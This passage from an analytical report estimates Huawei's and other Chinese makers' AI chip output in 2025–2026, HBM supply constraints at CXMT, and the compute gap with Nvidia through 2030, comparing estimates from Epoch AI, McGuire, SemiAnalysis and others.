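HBM is also harder to make. Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of CXMT's memory dies for HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, are good enough to stack, and that 70 percent of the eight-layer stacks then work:

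HBM yield = 0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

Taller stacks fail more often because one bad connection can ruin the stack. If each layer adds the same risk, a process that succeeds with 70 percent of eight-layer stacks will succeed with about 59 percent of twelve-layer ones. The overall yield would then fall to about 21 percent, even if the memory dies were no worse.

### CXMT's output in late 2026

CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by the end of August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October, citing two people familiar with the plans, that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Its yield was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK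 Hynix, the market leader. With SK Hynix's yield, CXMT would get nearly three times as much usable memory from the same wafers.

A yield of 20 to 30 percent is about what Wang and colleagues had assumed for the older HBM3, and they expected HBM3E yields to be lower. But one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. CXMT's product will probably also cost more than foreign HBM3E. The company has sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve the yield.

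Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and XMC would supply enough HBM for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026 looks too high given the late start. HBM3E from wafers started in November or December will mostly end up in chips finished in 2027, so most of the 2026 supply would have to be HBM3. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce even eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip that generation. However, none of these reports gives the number of stacks CXMT has shipped, and Huawei may be using a custom design that does not fit the standard generations.

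### How much the 950PR helps

Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips, or 750,000, to be 950PRs. These avoid the HBM shortage because they probably use memory similar to LPDDR. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities, so the memory limit for this chip is the much larger supply of ordinary DRAM.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. They considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher mainly because of the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Ascends with HBM falls slightly, from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026, and that most of those still use foreign memory. By these estimates, Patel and colleagues were roughly right about HBM but underestimated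 how many chips Huawei would make without it.

Huawei's plan to make only 750,000 950PRs suggests that HBM is not the only constraint. The 950PR doesn't need HBM, so if SMIC could make millions more logic dies, Huawei could use them to make more of these chips. SMIC's capacity may be smaller than SemiAnalysis thinks, ordinary memory may be too expensive, or customers may not want more chips with such low bandwidth.

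The evidence still points to HBM as the main constraint on Huawei's best chips. Patel and colleagues note that in 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. A year later, Reuters' sources said that Chinese designers could not get enough advanced memory to increase production and were paying several times the usual price through unofficial channels. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei.

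### Competition between Chinese chip designers

For smaller companies, logic may be just as scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of 7 nm wafers a more immediate problem for China than chip design. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC's utilisation rate is 93.7 percent, but this does not by itself confirm a 7 nm shortage, because the figure covers all of SMIC's factories and much of the demand is for less advanced chips that support AI processors.

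The shortages have already affected prices and sales. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive. Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations because of tighter chip supply, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). If Huawei's dedicated plants succeed, they could free capacity at SMIC for Cambricon and others, but those companies would still need memory.

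Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba increase production. Alibaba is well placed to compete for this HBM because it owns nearly 4 percent of CXMT and is one of its most important customers. HBM that goes to Alibaba instead of Huawei still ends up in Chinese AI chips, so a smaller share for Huawei would reduce Huawei's output but not necessarily China's.

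## Estimates of China's AI chip output and the compute it adds up to

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so outsiders estimate the number from leaks, market data and the supply of parts. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000, which the US Commerce Department gave in June 2025, to 812,000, from the research firm IDC, whose data appeared in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

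Several other figures come from people who know Huawei's plans. Bloomberg's sources expected the company to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025 (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). Two insiders said in March 2026 that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs that year, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026). The Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI, reported that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types.

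McGuire used two cases. His median case follows the upper end of the public estimates he found, and his high case doubles the median case to test whether Huawei could come close to Nvidia even then.

| Source | Date | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers, and its basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | – | AI chips made in China; official statement |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, in McGuire | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | – | Planned production |
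| The brokerage Bernstein, in Epoch AI | by early 2026 | 700,000 | – | 910Bs and 910Cs in equal numbers; analysts' estimate |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million | Chips shipped; supply of dies and HBM, with no new foreign HBM in 2026 |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | about 300,000 | 600,000 | 910Cs only; unnamed sources |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | Upper end of public estimates, then assumed growth |
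| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | Twice the median case |
| Two insiders, in RTHK | March 2026 | – | 750,000 | 950PRs only; planned shipments |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | April 2026 | 812,000 | – | Chips shipped; market data |
| Wall Street Journal, in Epoch AI | by late 2026 | – | 1.5 million | Shipments Huawei expects |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Chips made; other analysts' figures for 2025, memory supply for 2026 |

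The evidence for about 800,000 chips in 2025 is fairly good. Patel and colleagues matched logic dies with HBM, IDC tracked shipments, and their totals nearly match. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 adds little support, because for the 910C it relies mainly on SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' estimate. Cambricon's annual report provides a separate check on IDC, since it shows sales of 117,436 chips in 2025 and IDC's figure for the company is around 116,000.

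McGuire chose 800,000 as a deliberately high figure and described it as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire's figure therefore looks about right for 2025.

Huawei's revenue is harder to reconcile with these counts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports $7.5 billion for 2025, which is about $9,400 for each of 800,000 chips. At $16,000, the price Blablová and Rahman found for a 910B, the same revenue would pay for only 470,000 chips. For 2026, if a 950DT sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion of the expected $12 billion, leaving about $4,700 for each of the other 1.18 million chips. Unless Huawei gives large customers steep discounts, or the revenue excludes chips it keeps for its own cloud service, the unit estimates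 are too high.

The estimates for 2026 also depend on Huawei's plans. Epoch AI modelled the memory supply for the 910C and the 950DT, but half of its 1.5 million chips are the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned to ship. The Wall Street Journal's figure also depends partly on Huawei's plans, so its match with Epoch AI's is weaker confirmation than it looks. RTHK reported that mass production would begin in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. Shipping 750,000 chips in six months would require 125,000 a month, nearly twice Huawei's 2025 average for all Ascends. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand, so a shortfall would probably come from limited production rather than a lack of buyers.

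### Dies, foreign parts and unsold chips

Bloomberg's sources also expected Huawei to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for between 800,000 and 1 million chips. The 910C and the Ascend 950 have two logic dies each, so the 600,000 910Cs in Bloomberg's report would take 1.2 million dies. The remaining 400,000 would be enough for 200,000 950s or 400,000 single-die 910Bs. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is well above Bloomberg's total, as that many 910Cs and 950s would need at least 3 million dies.

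Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips counts only those made entirely by Chinese suppliers. If that excludes all foreign parts, even 200,000 would be too high, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT produced hardly any HBM in 2025. The figure is more plausible as a count of chips with Chinese logic dies and foreign memory. Patel and colleagues reject it as a total, arguing that SMIC could soon make more than a million Ascend dies with a few percent of its advanced capacity.

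McGuire attributes a similarly low estimate to SemiAnalysis of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, limited by the HBM shortage. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 805,000 for that year includes chips with stockpiled foreign memory. They put the number of 910Cs that Chinese HBM alone could support in 2026 at 250,000 to 300,000. That range may be unrelated to the one McGuire cites, but the figures show how much the treatment of foreign memory can change an estimate.

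Production and sales can differ, and Cambricon is the only company that publishes both. It made about five times as many chips in 2025 as in 2024 but sold only about three times as many. Its totals also mix very different products. In 2024 they included roughly 14,000 chips for small devices, which sold for about 471 yuan each, compared with about 46,600 yuan for a Siyuan 590. Excluding the small chips, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold 25,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025.

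### The other Chinese makers

IDC counted 1.65 million AI accelerator cards from Chinese companies in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. The numbers in the last four rows of the table come from IDC's percentages.

| Maker | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of Chinese makers' shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 16% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 7% |
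| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | 5% |
| MetaX | about 65,000 | 4% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 145,000 | 9% |

Huawei's share of the compute is larger than its share of the cards, because most of its chips are more powerful. Epoch AI counts a Siyuan 590 as 0.26 H100e, so Cambricon's 110,000 chips add up to about 29,000 H100e. That is 5 percent of the 530,000 H100e that Huawei made in 2025. McGuire estimated 12 percent, but he assumed Cambricon sales of 300,000 chips.

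If all 838,000 cards from companies other than Huawei were as fast as a Siyuan 590, they would add about 220,000 H100e, and Huawei would have made 71 percent of China's compute in 2025, compared with the 80 percent that Epoch AI assumes. China's total is therefore roughly 25 to 40 percent higher than Huawei's.

The other makers are growing too. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent, with more than half from Huawei. That growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, far fewer than IDC's 1.65 million, presumably because DIGITIMES leaves out weaker cards. If Huawei ships 1.5 million of the 2026 total, the other makers will ship about 620,000.

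TrendForce expects chips designed by Chinese internet companies to take 23 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, and chips from suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon to take 56 percent (reported in Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). The internet companies' chips would then make up nearly 30 percent of the share held by Chinese chips, slightly more than Alibaba's and Baidu's combined share of Chinese cards in IDC's count.

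Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its best models, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI cites. That would be more than four times its 2025 sales. If all 500,000 were only as fast as a Siyuan 590, they would add 130,000 H100e.

### From 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents

The table splits Epoch AI's total for 2026 by where the chips' memory comes from, to show how much of it depends on foreign parts. The last column measures the same chips by memory bandwidth, dividing each chip's bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

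| Chip and memory | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| 910C, foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.789 | 339,000 | 411,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 | 287,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.587 | 880,000 | 1,150,000 |

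The 910C makes up 29 percent of the chips but 39 percent of the compute. Chips with foreign HBM provide 43 percent of the compute, the 950PRs another 43 percent, and chips with Chinese HBM 14 percent. Because Huawei is shifting to the less powerful 950, its compute rises 66 percent from 2025 to 2026 while its chip count rises 88 percent.

The total of 880,000 H100e is based on every 950 reaching Huawei's headline FP8 rate. It would be about 820,000 at the lower rates of the best 950PR and of the 28-core 950DT with 96 GB of memory, which is the capacity Epoch AI assumes.

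Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100e, so the gap splits as follows:

gap = (5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million) × (3.9 ÷ 0.587) ≈ 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. Performance per chip is the larger factor. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, in its current mix of models, it would still produce less than a sixth of Nvidia's compute. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors can be added, weaker chips account for 58 percent of the gap and lower chip output for 42 percent.

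The 6.6 figure compares the average Nvidia chip with the average Huawei chip at 8-bit or 16-bit precision. It is close to the B300's 6.75-fold lead over the Ascend 950 at 4-bit precision (FP4) only by coincidence. Nvidia's average is high partly because some of its 2026 chips are Rubins, which are much faster than the B300.

### Why Epoch AI also gives a gap near 200-fold

Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could produce with only Chinese-made HBM. For 2026, this excludes the 910Cs, the 950DTs with smuggled memory and all the 950PRs. That leaves 240,000 950DTs, equivalent to 121,000 H100s, or about half a percent of Nvidia's output.

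| | All Huawei chips | Only chips with Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of Huawei chips | 1,500,000 | 240,000 |
| Nvidia's lead in units | 3.9 | 25 |
| Nvidia's lead in performance per chip | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Nvidia's lead in compute | 26 | 190 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from leaving out 1.26 million chips. Epoch AI divides the gap differently, because it wants to separate the shortage of memory from the weakness of the chips:

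compute gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per GB of HBM ≈ 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

The factor of 73 comes from multiplying the ratio of chip numbers by the ratio of memory per chip. Nvidia makes 25 times as many chips as Huawei makes with Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 285 GB of memory per Nvidia chip, roughly three times the 96 GB of a 950DT. Nvidia's average chip is 7.7 times as powerful as a 950DT but has about three times the memory, so its compute per gigabyte is about 2.6 times as high, which matches Epoch AI's 2.7 apart from rounding.

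The same comparison gives Nvidia a 71-fold lead in memory bandwidth. This is slightly smaller than its 73-fold lead in memory capacity because a 950DT provides 4 TB/s from 96 GB, slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than the average Nvidia chip of 2026. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, so the 71-fold figure is more relevant to serving finished models, while the 200-fold figure is more relevant to training them.

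The gap narrows further when the bandwidth measure covers every chip Huawei makes. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's output has the bandwidth of about 20 million H100s, and Huawei's whole output has that of 1.15 million. The gap is roughly 18-fold in bandwidth, compared with 26-fold in compute.

The 200-fold figure is useful for judging how much compute China's HBM industry can support, though it may be too favourable to China because CXMT started late with HBM3E. If Chinese suppliers provide HBM for only half as many 950DTs, the gap doubles to almost 400-fold. The 200-fold figure overstates what China would lose without foreign memory in 2026, because it also excludes the 950PR, whose memory CXMT can probably supply in volume. Adding the 950PRs to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100e, or a 46-fold gap with Nvidia.

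### McGuire's 5 percent and 4 percent

McGuire reached shares close to Epoch AI's about nine months before Epoch AI did, using different inputs. He multiplied each company's chip numbers by the chips' advertised TPP. For Nvidia, he used 4.5 million chips in 2025, the middle of a range Jensen Huang had given, and assumed 50 percent growth to 6.75 million in 2026. He also assumed that a new Nvidia model makes up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second. In his high case for 2026, Huawei makes a million 910Cs and a million 950s.

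His result for 2026 can be rebuilt from the chips' TPP scores, taking the B300 as Nvidia's second-year model and Rubin, at a TPP of 140,000, as the new one:

Huawei: 1 million × 12,480 + 1 million × 8,000 ≈ 20 billion

Nvidia: 5.4 million × 54,000 + 1.35 million × 140,000 ≈ 481 billion

Huawei's share = 20 billion ÷ 481 billion ≈ 4 percent

In the median case, with half as many Huawei chips, the share is about 2 percent. The next table compares McGuire's high case with Epoch AI's estimate.

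| 2026 | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Nvidia's lead in units | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Nvidia's lead in performance per chip | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Nvidia's lead in compute | 23 | 26 |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 4.3% | 3.8% |

The two results agree partly because McGuire's assumptions offset one another. He assumes a third more Huawei chips than Epoch AI does, but also 14 percent more Nvidia chips. TPP also counts the B300's strong FP4 performance, which Epoch AI's H100-equivalent does not.

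McGuire got his 5 percent for 2025 by comparing 800,000 Huawei 910Cs with 4.5 million Nvidia chips, of which he assumed 80 percent were Blackwells and the rest Hoppers. The result is 5 percent if all the Blackwells were B300s and 7 percent if all were B200s, and Nvidia sold large numbers of both. But McGuire also counted every Huawei chip as a 910C. Epoch AI thinks about 200,000 were the weaker 910B, which would lower Huawei's compute by about a sixth and bring the result back towards 5 percent.

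A rough check against Epoch AI's sales data supports a figure in this range. Epoch AI estimates that the six chip designers it tracks, including Huawei, sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025. Huawei's 530,000 would be at most about 5 percent of that.

### How far the answer could move

Doubling Huawei's output in 2026 would cut the gap from 26-fold to 13-fold. That is more than Epoch AI considers likely. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's, a 17-fold gap. The known weak points in the estimate mostly suggest a lower total for Huawei. If no 950DTs with Chinese HBM appeared in 2026, the gap would be 30-fold, and if Huawei made only half the planned 950PRs, it would be 33-fold.

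The estimate for Nvidia could also be too low. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's past sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices. It estimated that Nvidia sold 2.54 million Blackwells up to October 2025, about 15 percent fewer than the 3 million implied by Huang's statement. If the 2026 figure is too low by the same proportion, the gap would widen to about 31-fold.

Counting other companies raises both countries' totals. If Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI compute, China's total is 1.1 million H100e, and Nvidia's is 21 times as large. McGuire estimates that Google's chips, called TPUs, added compute equal to 34 percent of Nvidia's in 2025. That is probably too high, because he assumed about a million of Google's newest model, the TPU v7. At Epoch AI's median price of $12,000 each, those chips would have cost all of the roughly $12 billion that Google spent on TPUs that year. The 34 percent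 figure may fit 2026 better, when Epoch AI expects v7 production to expand.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon delivered about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025. With one and a half Trainium2s counted as one H100, that is about 730,000 H100e, more than Huawei's output that year and about 8 percent of Nvidia's. AMD adds less. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's AI chip revenue was $4 billion to $5 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, against $111 billion for Nvidia's computing products in roughly the same period.

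The table applies these 2025 shares for Google and Amazon to 2026.

| Chinese side, million H100e | American side, million H100e | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 0.88 | Nvidia, 23 | 26 |
| Huawei with doubled output, 1.76 | Nvidia, 23 | 13 |
| All Chinese makers, 1.1 | Nvidia, 23 | 21 |
| Huawei, 0.88 | Nvidia, Google and Amazon, 33 | 37 |
| All Chinese makers, 1.1 | Nvidia, Google and Amazon, 33 | 30 |
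| All Chinese makers with doubled output, 2.2 | Nvidia, Google and Amazon, 33 | 15 |

The gap grows only from 26-fold to about 30-fold when the comparison is between the countries instead of their leading companies, because the additions largely cancel out. That figure falls within IFP's range of 21 to 49 times for the two countries.

Removing the memory shortage would change the result more than any of these adjustments. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies China could make on its most advanced lines. Five million 910Cs would equal 3.9 million H100e, or about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

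## Forecasts of both gaps to 2030

To keep its share of AI compute, China has to match Nvidia's growth in both chip numbers and chip performance. The break-even condition is:

required growth in China's chip count = growth in Nvidia's chip count × growth in the per-chip ratio

The per-chip ratio is the performance of Nvidia's average chip divided by the performance of China's. If Nvidia makes 50 percent more chips and the ratio doubles, China has to make three times as many chips to keep its share.

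McGuire's assumptions for 2026 and 2027 provide a worked example. He expects Nvidia to increase production 1.5-fold, from 6.75 million chips to 10.125 million. In his high case for 2026, Nvidia's average chip has 7.0 times the TPP of Huawei's mix of 910Cs and 950s. For 2027 he assumes that Huawei makes only 950s. If Nvidia makes only Rubins that year, the ratio rises to 17.5:

required growth = 1.5 × (17.5 ÷ 7.0) = 3.75

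Huawei would therefore have to go from 2 million chips to 7.5 million to keep its share at 4.3 percent. McGuire assumes 4 million in his high case, which would reduce the share to 2.3 percent. His own figure is 2 percent, partly because he also assumes that a fifth of Nvidia's 2027 chips are a newer model than Rubin. In his median case, with half as many Huawei chips, the share is 1 percent.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei will make nothing better than the Ascend 950 in 2027. The 960 is twice as fast, so if all 4 million chips were 960s, Huawei would keep its share. But a 960 needs more memory than a 950 and probably more silicon, so 4 million of them would be much harder to make.

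McGuire also writes that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's compute. That is true only if the increase is measured from 2025 output. A hundred times his high figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 is 80 million, and 80 million 950s would have 45 percent of the compute of 10.125 million Rubins. A hundred times the 4 million chips he assumes for 2027 would have more than twice Nvidia's compute.

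### Nvidia's and Huawei's next chips

Epoch AI's forecast of a 17.5-fold per-chip lead in 2027 is consistent with a steady lag of three to four years because Nvidia's chips have improved so quickly. If that improvement slows, the ratio will shrink. A company four years behind in late 2028 would match the B200 of late 2024, at 9,000 trillion operations per second in FP4. Epoch AI's median estimate for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, is 38,000 trillion, only 4.2 times as much. Nvidia also expects to ship the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. Feynman would need about 157,000 trillion to keep the ratio at 17.5, but there is no published figure for its throughput.

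Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to improve little on Rubin because it assumes the two chips have the same amount of logic. Its estimates range from 35,000 to 70,000 trillion operations per second. Recent reports suggest that the denser Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed to 2028.

SMIC's processes are advancing slowly, which makes it harder for Huawei to improve its chips. The Ascend 950 and 960 use the same process, and Epoch AI expects the 970 to use one in 2028 that packs transistors only 20 percent more densely. Huawei therefore has to get most of its planned gains by putting more silicon in each package. If the design is otherwise unchanged, the 960 needs about 1,600 square millimetres of logic, twice as much as the 950 and about as much as Nvidia's Blackwell.

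Larger packages raise performance per chip but increase total output much less, because a chip with twice the silicon also uses twice as many wafers. They also contain more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more logic and memory.

Nvidia can also enlarge its packages, while using denser silicon. Feynman will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI calculates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, against 137 million for the 970. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will stay behind, assuming that SMIC can't get past a process equivalent to 5 nm this decade because Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

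### What Huawei changed in September 2026

After Epoch AI made its forecast, Huawei brought forward the release of its next chips. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reported that the 960DT, the version for training models and generating text, would arrive nine months earlier than planned. The 960PR, the version for processing prompts, would arrive one quarter earlier.

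The table compares the new plan with the one Huawei presented in September 2025. The new rates come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which relays a report in The Register. Throughput is in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Date, 2025 plan | Date, 2026 plan | FP8, 2025 plan | FP8, 2026 plan | FP4, 2025 plan | FP4, 2026 plan | Memory, 2026 plan |
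|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 192 GB at 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 288 GB at 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 | – | 7,200 | – | 28,000 | 384 GB at 38.4 TB/s |

The 2025 plan had only one entry for the 960, so the table repeats it for both versions. An Ascend 990 is due in 2030, but Huawei has not published its specifications.

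Some of these figures are not well documented. *Ascend 910* reports that the origin of The Register's numbers for the 960DT could not be traced, but they match the totals Huawei gives for its 4,096-chip system. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) also reports the doubling of the 960PR's FP4 rate. The 980's bandwidth is the most doubtful figure because it exceeds the 31 TB/s that Epoch AI expects from Rubin Ultra, while CXMT is only beginning to make HBM3E.

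The early date also matters less to buyers of complete systems. According to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), Huawei will start selling the air-cooled version of its 960 SuperPoD in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth. Huawei originally planned to release a 960 SuperPoD in the fourth quarter.

The next table compares each company's fastest chip at the end of each year to show how the revision changes Nvidia's lead. It leaves out Feynman and assumes that Rubin and Rubin Ultra are half as fast at FP8 as at FP4.

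| End of year | Chips compared | FP4 ratio, 2025 plan | FP4 ratio, 2026 plan | FP8 ratio, 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin and Ascend 950 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 2027 | Rubin and Ascend 960 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra and Ascend 970 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch AI's 17.5-fold ratio is therefore a fair forecast only until the 960DT ships. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the ratio will halve in early 2027, and at FP4 it will halve again when the 960PR arrives. A Feynman chip twice as fast as Rubin Ultra would double the ratios for 2028.

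The lag changes less. At FP4, the revised 970 would slightly outperform Nvidia's B300 about three years after the B300's release, whereas the original 970 would have come close to the B200 four years after the B200's release. At FP8, which matters more for training, the revised 970 is slower than planned and falls further short of the B200. Epoch AI's range of three to four years still looks reasonable, with the FP4 lag at the lower end and the FP8 lag at or slightly above the upper end.

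### LogicFolding

To get around SMIC's limits, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers fit in the area of one. Hybrid bonding joins the layers by pressing tiny copper pads on the two dies directly together. This allows far more connections than the solder bumps used in HBM, so designers can split a single circuit between the layers.

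Stacking also saves time and power by shortening the wires inside the chip, since a signal can move to the other layer instead of crossing the die. Huawei hopes to eventually stack memory on logic too. In today's packages, data enters a logic die through its edges, so doubling the die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles the room for memory connections. Memory bonded to the face of the die could use the whole area for connections.

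Huawei is starting with its Kirin phone chips, which are small and produce little heat. It reports that the partly folded 2026 Kirin has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area, uses 41 percent less power and runs at a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. But Huawei measured the power saving at a reduced voltage and clock speed, and the higher speed at full voltage, so the chip can't achieve both gains at once.

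Large AI dies are much harder to stack than phone dies. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of phone dies work, so about half of randomly chosen pairs work. Epoch AI calculates that at the same defect density, only about 1 percent of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei can improve on this by using smaller dies and testing them before bonding. About 35 of every 100 dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work. Pairing all 100 without testing would produce about six good stacks, while pairing only the working dies would produce up to 17, minus any that fail during bonding.

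China has advantages in this kind of manufacturing. It has a large packaging industry, its memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and US export controls don't cover most bonding machines. The controls do cover some of the equipment for making the vertical connections needed for three or more layers.

Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. On its Kirin roadmap, density rises from 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers of the 2025 Kirin's logic would hold only 310 million in the same area, so Huawei will need denser layers or more of them.

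The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030, two years after Feynman is scheduled to stack denser dies. Even if the technique works, it will help more with the per-chip lag than with total output. A two-layer chip needs twice the silicon of a single-layer chip of the same area, so apart from the gains from shorter wires, LogicFolding doesn't get more compute out of each wafer.

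### Output in 2028

Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. The table shows how the sources of the gap change from 2026.

| Nvidia relative to Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per GB of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | about 200 | about 100 |
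| Memory bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

The memory shortage eases as CXMT expands and its yields improve. But Nvidia moves to chips with much more compute per gigabyte of memory, which cancels out most of China's progress. By 2028, China's weaker chips account for nearly as much of the gap as the memory shortage.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's share will double from half a percent in 2026, while McGuire estimates that it will halve from 4 percent to 2 percent by 2027. The forecasts differ mainly because McGuire counts all of Huawei's chips, while Epoch AI's estimate counts only those with Chinese HBM and so starts much lower.

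The Huawei estimate depends on CXMT expanding its HBM production as fast as Wang and colleagues expect, and the Nvidia estimate depends on how much memory Rubin Ultra has. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, but reports range from 192 GB to 1 TB. With the same total HBM supply, Nvidia could make a third more chips at 192 GB each, but only about a quarter as many at 1 TB. If throughput per chip stayed the same, the gap with Huawei would be roughly 130-fold at 192 GB and 25-fold at 1 TB.

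The earlier date for the 960DT is unlikely to raise these output figures, because the chip needs so much memory. One 960DT uses 288 GB, enough for three 96 GB 950DTs, which together have 1.5 times its FP8 throughput. While HBM is scarce, switching to the 960DT sooner could therefore reduce total compute. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has already put off a wider international launch because supply is short.

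The 960PR could make more difference. It has the same bandwidth per gigabyte as the 950PR, which suggests it uses the same kind of cheaper memory instead of HBM. Epoch AI had seen no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would use such memory again.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow about 4.3-fold between 2026 and 2028, so Huawei would need about 3.8 million H100e in 2028 to keep the share it has when all its chips are counted. Chinese HBM would support about 1 million of these. Supplying the rest would require about 2.8 million 960PRs, nearly four times the 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026. If each 960PR contained four dies the size of the 950's, and 35 to 58 percent of the dies worked, SMIC would need 14,000 to 23,000 wafers a month for them. SMIC could supply that many by SemiAnalysis's estimates of its capacity, but they would use most or all of the capacity that Nikkei reported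 for early 2026.

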